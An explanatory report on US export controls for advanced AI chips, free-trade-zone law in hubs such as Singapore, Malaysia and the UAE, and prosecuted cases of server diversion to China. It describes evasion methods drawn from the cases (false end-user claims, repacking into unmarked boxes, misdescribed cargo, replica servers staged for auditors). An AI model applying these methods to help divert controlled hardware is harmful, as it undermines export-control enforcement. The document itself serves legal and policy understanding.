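# Offshore leasing and free-trade-zone transit of restricted AI chips

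## Restricted AI chips and the export rules that follow them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations.

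Chinese companies have still obtained restricted computing power through two channels outside China. Offshore leasing means renting chips that stay in a data center in a third country, and it was largely lawful until November 2026. Free-trade-zone transit means sending servers onward through trading hubs, sometimes through zones that the host country treats as outside its customs territory for duties and taxes. Most goods pass through such places legally, but it is illegal to send restricted chips through them to a barred buyer without a licence.

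The stated reason for the controls is military. When BIS (2023) introduced its second round of chip rules, it argued that AI models trained on these chips can improve weapons design and speed up military planning, and that China wants them in order to surpass the forces of the United States and its allies.

### Chips, servers and clusters

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic consists of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An accelerator does thousands of these steps at once. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, such as the H100 and the H200.

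No single accelerator can train a leading AI model in a useful time. Developers connect thousands of them, and each chip handles a share of the data or of the model and exchanges results with the others. A trade-law summary, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, describes large clusters of chips as necessary to train the most advanced models. Quantity therefore matters as much to the regulator as the quality of any one chip, because several thousand stray accelerators in one building might be enough to train such a model, while a few dozen would not.

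Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them, and server makers such as Dell and Super Micro build them into machines that commonly hold eight AI chips each. The server maker may sell directly to a data center or through a distributor. The chips therefore usually cross borders inside whole servers, and several companies may stand between Nvidia and the end user.

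### Total processing performance

BIS decides which chips to restrict mainly by a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The full definition appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together.

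For example, Nvidia rates the large-server version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure already includes the formula's factor of 2, because it counts each step twice, so TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, and 989 × 16 gives almost the same result. Where the results differ, the highest one counts. Manufacturers also advertise speeds about twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips over zeros, but BIS counts only the ordinary, dense figure.

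The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. In 2023 BIS added another measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. It did so because buyers could otherwise get the same total computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls in the top restricted class if its performance density is at least 5.92, which means its logic circuits occupy about 270 square millimetres or less.

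Chips above these thresholds belong to category 3A090 on the US control list. The most powerful fall under 3A090.a, and a band of weaker ones falls under 3A090.b. Category 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips, and related entries ending in ".z" cover equipment that would otherwise be classified elsewhere on the list. An H100 built into a Dell server is therefore still controlled. BIS also requires US exporters to put the category on the commercial invoice, partly so that a company receiving the machine overseas can tell what it has bought.

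### How US law reaches a server already abroad

BIS defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. That definition alone would miss most of the chip trade, since a server can go from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Singapore without entering the United States. The rules cover most of this trade through two other terms, reexport and in-country transfer. A reexport sends an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the end use or end user of such an item within one foreign country. An item of US origin stays subject to the EAR however many times its owners resell it, according to BIS's online guidance for companies outside the United States.

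A chip made in Taiwan is not of US origin in the ordinary sense, and here the foreign direct product rule comes in. Under the version that BIS had in force in 2024, a foreign-made chip or server came under the EAR if it met two conditions:

- The item is in one of the restricted categories, and it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product.
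- The seller knows that the item is going to one of the listed countries of concern, or to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever that company takes delivery.

The rule applied if the Chinese-headquartered company was a party to the deal in any role, whether as purchaser, intermediate recipient or end user. It now covers items bound for any country, a scope that BIS kept in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

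Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells an H100 server to a distributor in Singapore, the distributor sells it to a data center in Malaysia, and the data center later hands it over to another Malaysian company. The sale from Singapore to Malaysia is a reexport, and the last step is an in-country transfer. At each step, the company giving up the server must check whether it needs a US licence.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's category, its final destination, who will use it and for what. BIS can still approve exports that need a licence. It publishes a review policy for each kind of case, under which it presumes approval, weighs each application on its merits, or presumes denial. A company that ships without a required licence risks civil penalties, and BIS can cut it off from US exports altogether, which is a serious threat to a foreign firm whose business is reselling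 US technology.

Much of this depends on "knowledge", which in the EAR covers awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. BIS can infer knowledge from warning signs that a seller ignored, so a distributor cannot protect itself simply by not asking questions.

### The headquarters test

In October 2022, BIS (2022) issued the first chip controls, which applied to chips bound for China (here including Hong Kong) or Macau. Because the controls depended on destination, they left an obvious loophole. A year later, BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China.

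BIS responded with the headquarters test. Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send a restricted chip anywhere in the world if it knows the chip is destined for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. It said it wanted to stop Chinese firms from setting up cloud or data servers in other countries and training their models there.

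For a Chinese internet company with a subsidiary in Malaysia, this closed the direct route. Malaysia itself was not then a restricted destination, and a Malaysian-owned data center could buy the same chips freely. The subsidiary could not, because of who owned it. But nothing comparable stopped the subsidiary, or its parent in Beijing, from renting time on the chips that the Malaysian-owned data center had bought. The test looks at the company for which the chip is destined, and a tenant does not normally take delivery of anything. (BIS has since made claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.)

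BIS knew about the gap. In the same October 2023 document, it listed Chinese access to foreign data centers among its concerns and asked cloud providers to comment on possible further rules, including a duty to check who their customers are. A licence requirement aimed at remote access did not come until three years later.

### The timeline, and a year of confusion

| Date | What BIS did | Main effect |
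|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Issued the first controls on advanced AI chips | Exporters need a licence for China and Macau |
| October 2023 | Adopted TPP, performance density and the headquarters test | Exporters need a licence for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, and for more countries |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licence requirement for the top chips, with most compliance due from 15 May 2025 |
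| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | The worldwide requirement never takes practical effect; the headquarters test continues |
| January 2026 | Eased its review policy for the H200 and similar chips | Case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau |
| November 2026 | Issued a rule on remote access and diversion | New licence requirements for some data centers and for five more countries |

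BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers, each with different terms of access to chips. It also put controls on the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Industry and several US allies objected, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with most of it.

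When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether the headquarters test for the top chips had gone too, because the rule had moved the test from its old place in the regulations into that requirement. BIS did not settle the matter until 31 May 2026, more than a year later. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), it said that the test dated from 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule, and still applied to Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China. A legal note, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), presents the guidance as a direct reply to industry confusion. On BIS's account the test never lapsed, but the muddled written position still matters when judging a shipment from that year, because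 what the seller knew is part of the offence. BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

### Which chips may now go to China

Chips below all the 3A090 thresholds need no licence under that category, though other parts of the EAR may still apply. In 2023, BIS created an exception for chips in the 3A090.b band. The exporter notifies BIS in advance and may ship if BIS does not object within 25 days.

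The larger change came with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 fits, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of about 4,800, and so does AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits. For chips that fit, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the exporter certifies a long list of things:

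- Sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take manufacturing capacity away from them.
- The total computing power of the model shipped to China and Macau will be no more than half of what US customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer is not a military user and has procedures for checking its own customers.
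- BIS will receive a list of the remote users in China and seven other places, and of remote users whose parent companies are based there.

Because of the testing condition, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that this routing also let the US government collect a 25% tariff on them.

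The easing applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports to China from third countries, and for Chinese-headquartered companies taking delivery outside China and Macau. From January 2026, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in China than for the same chips at its own site in Malaysia, yet it could rent them from someone else in Malaysia without a comparable licence.

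Few chips reached China at first. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found deliveries still negligible in July, even though more Chinese buyers had US licences. The Chinese government also had to approve imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. It is unclear how that requirement fits with the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' foreign sites, though BIS can grant a licence despite that presumption.

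Sales then rose quickly, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. As of that announcement, a Chinese buyer could in principle get an H200 under licence, but Nvidia was not supplying any.

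### Moving the chip or moving the work

The January 2026 conditions on remote users show how far BIS had already shifted its attention from where a chip is located to who logs in to it. But those conditions applied only to licences for shipping chips to China, and a data center in Malaysia that already owned its chips did not need to apply for one. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said it aimed to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment.

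A server diverted to its user in transit leaves evidence such as invoices, customs declarations, a serial number, and an empty rack where an inspector expected a machine. A leased server stays at its documented location, and the customer sends it data and code over a network and receives the trained model back.

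## What law applies inside a free trade zone

A free trade zone is an area, often beside a port or airport, where traders can bring in foreign goods without paying import duty or tax. They pay only if the goods later enter the host country's market. The modern form dates from 1959, when Ireland opened a zone at Shannon. There are now about 7,000 worldwide, according to the Green Customs Initiative's *Free Trade Zones, Trans-shipment and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2025).

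The standard legal definition of a free zone comes from the Revised Kyoto Convention, a treaty on customs procedures that the World Customs Organization (WCO) administers. The WCO's *Specific Annex D* (2008) defines a free zone as a part of a country's territory where goods generally count as outside the customs territory "insofar as import duties and taxes are concerned". The goods are exempt from these charges but are still in the country, so a zone in Malaysia remains under Malaysian criminal law and trade controls. The annex also allows customs officers to check goods in a zone at any time.

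Some governments read the definition differently. Polner and Kagawa (2018), in *Addressing challenges related to Customs controls in free zones*, reported that some countries treat their zones as outside the customs territory altogether, and that some deny their customs service any jurisdiction over the goods there. An older version of the treaty may have encouraged this view. The United Nations' *Annex Concerning Free Zones* (1979) states in its introduction that goods in a zone "are not subject to the usual Customs control", a sentence that the revised annex dropped.

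The revised annex also binds few countries. As of April 2025, only 34 of the convention's 137 parties had accepted it, according to the Green Customs Initiative. Singapore was among them, China had accepted it with reservations, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had not accepted it. What a customs officer may do in a particular zone therefore depends mostly on the host country's statutes.

### Neighbouring terms

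| Term | Meaning | How it differs from a free trade zone |
|---|---|---|
| Free port | A port, or a whole city, that charges few or no import duties | It can cover an entire territory, as in Hong Kong |
| Bonded warehouse | A building where importers store goods under customs control before paying duty | Customs approves the stock records and limits the length of stay |
| Transit | Passage through a country on the way to another | It is a movement and can happen far from any zone |
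| Transshipment | Transfer from one ship, aircraft or truck to another on the way | It is also a movement, though it often happens in a zone |
| Re-export, in customs law | Export of goods that someone had earlier imported | The goods have formally entered the country first |

The Kyoto annex allows a time limit on goods in a free zone only in exceptional circumstances. Traders can sell goods to one another while the goods are in a free zone or a bonded warehouse.

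Transshipment requires little paperwork wherever it takes place. The WCO's *Specific Annex E* (2008) requires only one customs declaration for a transshipped consignment and allows an ordinary commercial or transport document to supply the description of the goods.

The EAR uses "reexport" more broadly, even for a direct flight from Taiwan to China. The customs distinction between transshipment and re-export still matters for trade statistics. The Green Customs Initiative explains that, for ozone-depleting chemicals, governments have agreed that only the countries of origin and destination report a transshipped cargo, while a hub that imports and re-exports a cargo reports both the import and the re-export. If a hub counts servers the same way, a transshipped server may not appear in its import and export figures.

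### Why honest traders and diverters use the same zones

Suppose a distributor keeps servers in Singapore for customers across Southeast Asia. Most trading hubs charge no customs duty on computers, but Singapore's 9% goods and services tax on a $300,000 server would be $27,000. Outside a zone, the distributor might have to pay the tax and then reclaim it, even though it always planned to export the server. In a zone, it can hold the server untaxed until it finds a customer, split a bulk delivery among several buyers, and repack the goods for air freight. The Kyoto annex expressly permits the repacking and the resale. It also recommends that customs not require a separate declaration for goods arriving directly from abroad if the accompanying documents already contain the information.

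All of this is equally useful to someone who wants to hide where a server is going. Polner and Kagawa, who both worked at the WCO, describe forged documents, relabelled goods, and bills of lading (the carrier's receipts for cargo) that smugglers switch once a shipment reaches the zone. They rate transit and transshipment as the riskiest activities because both make it easier to disguise a shipment's origin and final destination.

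Company registration is another weak point. In 2010, the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reported that zones often had weak procedures for registering companies and inspecting goods. It also found poor record-keeping and poor coordination between zone authorities and customs. A chip seller may deal only with a newly formed company in a zone, and the zone's register may not show who owns or controls that company.

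Hard numbers on the misuse of free trade zones are scarce, and the best-known ones concern goods other than chips. In 2018, the OECD and the European Union's intellectual property office found that each additional free trade zone in an economy was associated with about 6% more counterfeit exports by value. This correlation doesn't establish that zones cause counterfeiting, since governments may build them where trade of every kind is already heavy. Counterfeits are also an imperfect comparison. Counterfeiters have to hide what the goods are or where they were made, whereas chip diverters move genuine products and have to hide who will use them, so a customs officer who opens the box may find exactly what the documents describe.

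The OECD followed its research with a formal recommendation in October 2019. According to RUSI's *Free Trade Zones and Financial Crime*, the OECD called for customs and law enforcement to have direct oversight of trade inside zones, and an accompanying code of conduct set conditions for calling a zone "clean".

### A stop in a zone under the EAR

US law gives a foreign free trade zone no special status. BIS's *Part 734* of the EAR, which defines exports and reexports, treats an item shipped through one or more countries on its way to a destination as an export or reexport to that destination. The United States also applies the EAR inside its own foreign trade zones and to goods that cross its territory between two other countries.

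To see how this works, take some shipments in mid-2025, when BIS was not enforcing a general licence requirement for Singapore or Malaysia. (In November 2026 it announced one for those two and three other countries, as reported in CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026).)

If a server maker in Taiwan sends H100 servers to Shenzhen, and a freight company moves them between aircraft in a free trade zone at Singapore's airport, the shipment is a reexport from Taiwan to China under the EAR. The maker needs a licence before the servers leave Taiwan, however long they stay in Singapore and whatever Singapore's customs service calls the stop. The rule can also help honest traders. If the same servers pass through the zone on their way to a data centre in Australia, they count as a reexport to Australia, not to Singapore.

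Storage is harder to judge because there may be no final buyer yet. Say a distributor buys servers for stock, keeps them in a Malaysian zone, and sells them four months later to a trader who ships them to China. If the maker expected the distributor to sell in Malaysia, the maker's shipment was a reexport to Malaysia. The trader's shipment is a separate reexport to China, for which the trader needs a licence. But if the maker knew from the start that the stock was going to China, its shipment was also a reexport to China. The route is the same in both cases, so a prosecutor would have to prove what the maker knew or which warning signs it ignored.

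The distributor might also sell the servers to a new user inside the zone. That sale would be an in-country transfer, and the headquarters test would apply to the buyer.

Assembling the chips into servers does not help a diverter either. If a company brings H100 chips into a Malaysian industrial zone and builds them into servers, the foreign direct product rule covers the servers as well as the chips, even if customs officials regard the servers as Malaysian products. A server can fall under this rule even if controlled US-origin content makes up no more than 25% of its value. The 25% provision, under which BIS generally does not regulate such foreign-made goods, limits a different ground of jurisdiction.

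US law still applies to the goods abroad, but US officials have less freedom to act there. BIS may investigate and check shipments abroad, but its regulations require officials to act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. Under the same regulations, complying with US law does not excuse a breach of foreign law, or the reverse, so someone shipping restricted servers out of a Malaysian zone has to satisfy both systems. Malaysian law determines whether a Malaysian officer can stop the shipment.

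### Laws written for nuclear smuggling

The A. Q. Khan network, the best-known case of illicit trade through a free-zone hub, helps explain why many trade-control laws in the hub countries aim mainly at weapons of mass destruction. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, ran the network from the late 1980s until 2003, selling uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Its main trading base was Dubai, where free zones and a large re-export business made onward shipments routine. Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir ran a computer company there that President George W. Bush called a front in February 2004. According to a Malaysian police report from the same month, a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts under contract for a Dubai company and sent them to Dubai in four consignments. The factory's management said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October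 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship travelling from Dubai to Libya and found centrifuge parts on board.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, obliges every state to control the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. AI chips are general-purpose products, and the resolution does not require states to control them as such.

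Singapore has had such a law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, since 2003. It covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering. Its list of controlled goods follows the multilateral export-control regimes, in which groups of supplier states agree on what to restrict, and a catch-all clause covers unlisted goods connected with weapons of mass destruction. The United States created the 3A090 category outside those regimes, so Singapore does not control a chip simply because BIS does. Some AI servers may still fall under older entries for powerful computers or encryption equipment. The Green Customs Initiative notes that customs oversees Singapore's ten free trade zones, and some transshipments through them need a permit.

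Hong Kong is a free port, so traders there have less need of a special zone. Its Import and Export Ordinance requires licences to import or export strategic goods, and for the most sensitive of them even in transit. The list of controlled goods follows the multilateral regimes. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an exporter needs the same licence to send H100s to a warehouse in Hong Kong as to one in Shenzhen.

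The UAE adopted its first general export-control statute in 2007, after the Khan affair and under US pressure, and replaced it in 2021. The current law covers re-export, transit and transshipment, including in free zones. But goods in the UAE's 45 zones are exempt from the usual customs procedures, according to the Green Customs Initiative, although officers may inspect for prohibited goods and review documents if they suspect something illegal. Since 2023, BIS has also required a licence to send the top chips to the UAE.

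### Malaysia before and after July 2025

Malaysia's zones operate under the Free Zones Act 1990, which exempts goods from customs duty and several other taxes. The act provides for commercial zones, where companies trade, repack and forward goods, and industrial zones, where they manufacture. The Strategic Trade Act 2010 governs export control and applies inside the zones as it does elsewhere in the country.

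In early 2025, it was unclear whether the Strategic Trade Act covered AI chips. In February, the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, answered allegations of chip smuggling by pointing to the act and its coverage of strategic goods "including semiconductors", as reported in WorldECR's *Malaysia denies chip smuggling claims, reaffirms export control commitments* (2025). In June, his ministry stated that servers using Nvidia and AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The two statements are compatible if the act's list included some semiconductors but not AI servers as a class. Still, anyone who had heard only the first would have overestimated Malaysian officers' power to act on a shipment of H100 servers bound for China.

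Malaysia began requiring permits for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin on 14 July 2025, when its Strategic Trade Controller issued Directive 1/2025. The trade ministry (MITI) announced the directive in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) and described it as a way to close regulatory gaps while the ministry considered adding the chips to the controlled list.

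The legal basis is narrower than the announcement. MITI relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a catch-all for goods that are not on the list. The section works in steps:

- A person who intends to ship an unlisted item knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that it will go to a "restricted activity".
- That person must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the shipment.
- The authorities decide whether to allow it, and the shipper then obtains a permit.

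A restricted activity is one that supports the development, production, use or spread of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a transaction with someone engaged in such work. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a shipper with no reason to suspect a weapons link does not, on a plain reading, have to notify anyone. Chips going to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work are a large part of the trade the United States wants to stop, but the law firm Baker McKenzie thought it unclear how closely Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, would examine them.

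In other respects, the directive is broader than MITI's announcement. It is not limited to US-origin chips, and it also covers computers. Its main chip category copies the scope of 3A090, including the thresholds for TPP and performance density. Baker McKenzie notes that a permit application must include a re-export licence from the originating country. When the directive applies to a US-controlled chip, Malaysia in effect requires BIS to have already approved the shipment.

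An individual who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit. According to Rahmat Lim, an individual who breaks it unknowingly still faces up to five years in prison.

More than a year later, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) still described the permit as a general condition for US AI chips to leave the country. That description is closer to MITI's announcement than to section 12. If a trader were prosecuted for shipping without notice when nobody had suspected a weapons use, the trader would have a serious argument that section 12 did not apply. Adding the chips to the controlled list would remove that argument.

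The directive also covers only chips that are leaving or passing through Malaysia. Teoh reported that Malaysia requires no licence to import chips and that data centers do not have to disclose their end users. On 12 November 2026, reporters asked the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about a company alleged to have channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. If the company had bought GPUs for its own use in data centers, Johari replied, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports the remark and Johari's plan for a law under which new data centers would disclose their operators, locations and numbers of GPUs.

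A week later, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review whether companies had re-exported chips brought into or routed through the country. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that the review will apply Malaysian law. A shipment could therefore pass the review and still violate the EAR.

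### Why a host need not enforce US controls

Under international law, a state may not enforce its laws on another state's territory without that state's consent. The United States can prosecute a Malaysian trader who comes within its reach, or cut the trader off from US goods, but it cannot order Malaysian customs to hold the trader's cargo. Every UN member must carry out Security Council sanctions, but the US chip controls are unilateral, so other governments can copy them, help enforce them or ignore them.

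World trade rules also favour letting transit cargo through. The WCO's *Freedom of transit* describes a World Trade Organization agreement that restricts inspections and formalities between the customs office where a transit journey begins and the one where it ends. Those rules have security exceptions, so they would probably not stop a hub from controlling AI chips, but the hub has to pass a law to do so.

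Singapore distinguishes between enforcing its own law and enforcing other countries' chip controls. In an April 2025 advisory, its customs service and trade ministry called those controls "unilateral" and warned companies not to use their association with Singapore to evade them. They threatened action under Singapore's own law against "fraudulent or dishonest practices", according to WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025). In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Lying to a supplier can be a crime in Singapore whether or not the country has any chip controls. This approach leaves a gap, because a reseller who deceived nobody could still break the EAR by selling to a Chinese company without a licence.

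Hub governments still have practical reasons to cooperate, because their data centers depend on US chips. When MITI announced the July 2025 directive, it told companies to respect the international obligations that applied to them or risk secondary sanctions, which are penalties a country imposes on foreign firms for their dealings with others. After BIS announced its new rule in November 2026, Johari advised Malaysian data centers to comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help the United States check how companies use AI chips in Singapore, according to Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026).

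Teoh reported that Singapore's authorities complained of receiving "limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts in a 2025 investigation. Chen (2026) argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Washington has become more willing to act alone on chips, even at its partners' expense. The hubs also face pressure from China, whose foreign ministry objected in June 2025 to "any act of coercing other countries" into restricting their cooperation with China.

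## How restricted servers have moved through transit hubs

Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have described a similar sequence in most of their public cases:

1. A company outside China orders servers from a manufacturer or distributor, sometimes with money from China.
2. The company tells the seller that it will use the servers itself, or names another user outside China.
3. The seller delivers the servers to a hub such as Singapore or Malaysia.
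4. Someone ships them onward, often after repacking them or changing their description.

The second step matters most. An order placed openly by a Chinese-headquartered buyer would fail the headquarters test, so the trade depends on a seller who believes the false statement or chooses not to question it.

Courts have tested few of these accounts. A grand jury approves a US indictment after hearing only the prosecution's side, and a criminal complaint, which comes earlier, rests on an investigator's sworn statement. The firmest facts come from guilty pleas by a Texas businessman, his company, and a contractor in the Super Micro case. Nearly everything else prosecutors have described is still allegation, and the law presumes the defendants innocent.

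### The seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs has reported the clearest link between AI servers and a free trade zone. On 5 June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport opened an air consignment sent to the airport's free trade zone. The paperwork described computer components, but the consignment contained 72 servers with advanced AI chips. Customs valued the servers at 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), including duties and taxes, and announced the seizure three weeks later, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

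Customs said the cargo had come from one Asian country and was going to another. Its preliminary view was that a syndicate had routed the servers through Malaysia to avoid restrictions on a direct shipment. It did not name the syndicate, the chip manufacturer or either country, though China is the obvious guess for the destination. The valuation works out at about $180,000 a server, too rough to identify the chips.

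The Next Web treats the seizure as a sign that Malaysia is enforcing its 2025 permit requirement. That may be right, since Directive 1/2025 covers chips in transit. But a false cargo description is normally a customs offence, so officers could have stopped a shipment like this before the directive existed. The department was still investigating when it announced the seizure, and the article mentions no arrests or charges.

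The servers were in a free trade zone, but it is less clear that the zone helped the smugglers. A trader could also have sent misdescribed cargo through an ordinary transit shed at the same airport, and officers could still inspect the goods inside the zone, as they did. The Next Web describes such zones as a "laundering step" that hides where a shipment came from, but it does not attribute any such finding to customs.

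### Singapore's fraud case

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip that someone was exporting servers, possibly with Nvidia chips inside, to Malaysia. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of Aperia, a group of local technology companies, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a separate firm, Luxuriate Your Life.

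The following month, prosecutors told the court that the alleged offences involved more than $390 million. About $250 million of that concerned Wei, Woon and two suppliers, Dell and Super Micro, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025).

In July 2026, prosecutors charged four companies and added a third supplier, Asus, to the case. The main accusation, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), is that Wei, Woon and the group's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li faces a different accusation, that he told Super Micro in November 2023 that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the firm would hold the servers and lease them to other companies. Leasing out servers was lawful,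 so this would have been a plausible answer to a supplier's questions.

Police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (Singapore dollars) and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Prosecutors allege that Wei used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to buy a house, and Wei now faces 11 charges, according to Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* (2026).

On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of consenting to money laundering by two companies in which he was a key officer, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police allege that the servers were proceeds of crime because Aperia had obtained them by lying to its suppliers, and that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe they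 were. This theory lets Singapore pursue the next buyer in the chain without relying on export rules. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

That brings the total to five people and six companies. Reports of the November charges mention no plea or verdict.

There is little public information about where the servers went. The authorities have traced shipments from Singapore to Malaysia, but in March 2025 the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, did not identify the final destination. The authorities said only that the servers most likely contained items subject to US controls. If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, they contained more than 7,300 accelerators, but the reports do not include a chip count. Singapore has alleged a series of false statements and the use of a transit country. The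 charges as reported do not mention a free trade zone and do not depend on one.

### The Super Micro indictment

Super Micro is a Californian server maker and one of the suppliers in the Singapore case. US prosecutors filed a much larger case involving its products on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The three original defendants were:

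- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company and a member of its board
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer"

Super Micro is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that the men deceived the company's own compliance staff.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had executives at an unnamed Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though none of those involved had a licence.

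According to the Justice Department, Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on Super Micro servers between 2024 and 2025. News reports often give that figure as the value of the diverted technology, but the department quantifies diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers allegedly went to China. These shipments came around the AI Diffusion Rule's main compliance date, though the department's announcement does not connect the two. Prosecutors clearly believe the total diverted was much higher than $510 million, but they have not published a breakdown.

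To hide the missing machines, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers in a warehouse that Company-1 rented, for a visit by Super Micro's auditors in August 2025. Some of the replicas were back on display for a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them with switched labels and serial numbers. An inspector who only counted machines and read labels would probably have passed the site.

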